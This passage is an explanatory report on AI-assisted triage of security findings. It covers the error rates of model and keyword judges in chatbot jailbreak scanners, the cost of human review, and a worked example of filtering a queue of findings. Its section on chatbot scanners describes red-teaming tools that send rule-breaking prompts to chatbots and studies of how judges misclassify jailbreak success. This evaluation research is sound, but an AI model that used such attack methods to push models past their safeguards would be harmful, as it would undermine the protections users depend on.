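Cloudflare describes a scanning procedure in which some agents try to disprove each finding, and a fresh agent then checks the remaining findings against the source code. Using a fresh agent should reduce the influence of the first argument, but it can't remove errors that come from shared training. More rounds of review can also discard correct findings, as happened in AISLE's HoF-Bench.

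### Model judges in chatbot scanners

Some security tools test chatbots instead of ordinary software. They send prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules, and a judge decides whether each attack worked. The judge may be a keyword search or another language model. The tool then reports an attack success rate, which can be wrong if the judge misclassifies replies, even if the attacks and replies are recorded perfectly.

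Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) checked more than 1,000 verdicts by hand in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, an early comparison of four such scanners. The worst result was for Garak, which had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Word searches made crude mistakes, such as treating "unethical" as a sign of refusal when the chatbot had just said it was willing to produce unethical content. The scanners that used model judges were more reliable.

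Later studies found serious problems with model judges too. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found high disagreement among judges in 22 of Garak's 25 attack categories. Changing the judge could raise or lower the reported success rate by up to 33%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. A model trained for this task caught 97% of the harmful replies, while three small general-purpose models caught 6%, 17% and 65%.

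A tool's total can also be close to correct even when many of its verdicts are wrong. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), people found 48 successful attacks among 1,040 replies. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58, but only 13 of those were real successes. It wrongly counted the other 45 and missed 35 of the attacks that people had found.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the most relevant result for triage because its judges reviewed replies that another model had already flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these replies and, by the paper's counts, found only 1,437 harmful. (The paper's percentages reverse the two groups.) On average, the four judges did only slightly better than chance. Earlier tests had found that such judges agreed well with people, but those tests included many easy cases. Reviewing is much harder when every reply has already been flagged by another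 model. Some of the attacks also tried many prompts until a judge reported success, which tends to select replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

### What a human reviewer has to establish

A human reviewer first checks that the code behaves as the finding describes. The reviewer then has to establish whether an attacker can reach that code, whether the result breaks a protection the project promises, how serious the harm would be, and whether someone has already reported the flaw. The security consultancy SRLabs writes in *AI verification bottleneck* that almost all AI output in its audits needs expert review for reachability, context and impact.

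A detailed explanation can make a false finding more alarming. Semgrep's *Through a Scanner Falsely* describes an AI reviewer that reported a critical flaw involving the host header, the part of a web request that names the site. The reviewer warned that attackers could take over accounts, but nobody could exploit the supposed flaw.

Xiong and Zhang needed about 20 hours to label their 50 Java findings, or roughly 25 minutes each. Li and colleagues took about as long per warning in their project-scale study. Maintainers often take longer because their work includes reproducing the problem and discussing it with the reporter, and Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate one to eight hours per report. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent cost about $0.15 per finding.

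Experts don't always agree on whether a finding is real. The two people who labelled Xiong and Zhang's C and C++ sample initially agreed on 43 of 50 findings (86%). Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance (about 49% here) and 1 is perfect agreement. In Sun and colleagues' study, the initial labels matched in 179 of 200 cases. Both groups settled the remaining cases afterwards, but these figures suggest that a single reviewer's verdict can easily be wrong or at least debatable.

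Severity leaves even more room for disagreement, because the same flaw can be critical in one installation and harmless in another. Aniszczyk and colleagues note that outsiders, whether people or models, don't know how an organisation has set up the software or what data it protects. They advise each organisation to rate the risk for itself. Even a careful reporter therefore can't supply a severity rating that fits every user, though it is still an error for a model to rate an unreachable flaw as critical.

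### Dividing the work

In most published workflows, models search and prepare evidence, and people make the decision. GitHub had a model, mostly Claude Sonnet 3.5, review CodeQL findings and look for permission checks that CodeQL can't recognise. GitHub's researchers then verified the model's report. The login company Okta reports in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) that it got its best results when experts and agents worked together. Anthropic pays outside firms to check many of its models' findings.

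The guide by Aniszczyk and colleagues shifts much of the work from maintainers to the people who report flaws. Reporters should privately supply a proof of concept, a proposed patch and a test that will catch the flaw if it returns. They should also disclose how they used AI. Maintainers should publish what the software is meant to protect and which configurations they don't support. A reviewer can then cite that information when rejecting a finding that depends on an unsupported configuration. The guide also suggests using models to spot duplicates and help with triage.

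A proposed patch saves time only if it is mostly right. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* cites PatchBench, a test of AI agents on 213 C and C++ flaws. The best agent correctly repaired 59% of them. For 67 of them, no agent produced a correct repair. A maintainer who receives an AI-written patch therefore has to review both the finding and the repair.

### A queue of 100 findings

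Maintainers now receive reports of serious flaws in the same queue as poor reports, as CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) points out. Cloudflare's Bourzikas, quoted in CyberScoop, considers a bias towards speculative findings reasonable in a tool for exploring code but "ruinous" for a triage queue.

Suppose a queue has 100 findings, 20 of them real, and each takes an hour to check. A model removes 80% of the false findings and 22% of the real ones, the same loss as in *Sifting the Noise*:

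| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings | 20 | About 16 |
| False findings | 80 | 16 |
| Share that are real | 20% | 49% |
| Hours to check everything | 100 | About 32 |

If the team has only 32 hours, the filter is worth using. Checking 32 findings at random would miss most of the real flaws and uncover about six, while checking the filtered list would uncover about 16.

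If the team has time to check all 100, the filter saves about 68 hours but loses four real flaws, which is about 17 hours saved per lost flaw. That could be acceptable for minor flaws in an internal tool, but not for software that millions of people use, where a single serious flaw can create far more than 17 hours of work.

The trade-off also gets worse as scanners improve. If 90 of the 100 findings were real, the same filter would remove eight false findings and about 20 real ones, saving only 1.4 hours per lost flaw. A filter designed for a noisy static analyser could therefore do more harm than good on a newer scanner whose findings are mostly real.

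A team can lose fewer real findings by using the model to rank findings for review instead of deleting any. It can also send the types that models handle badly, such as weak cryptography, straight to a person. Spot checks of the rejected findings help, but small ones are unreliable. If four of the 68 rejected findings are real, a random check of ten will miss all four about half the time. Checking 30 lowers that chance to 9%.
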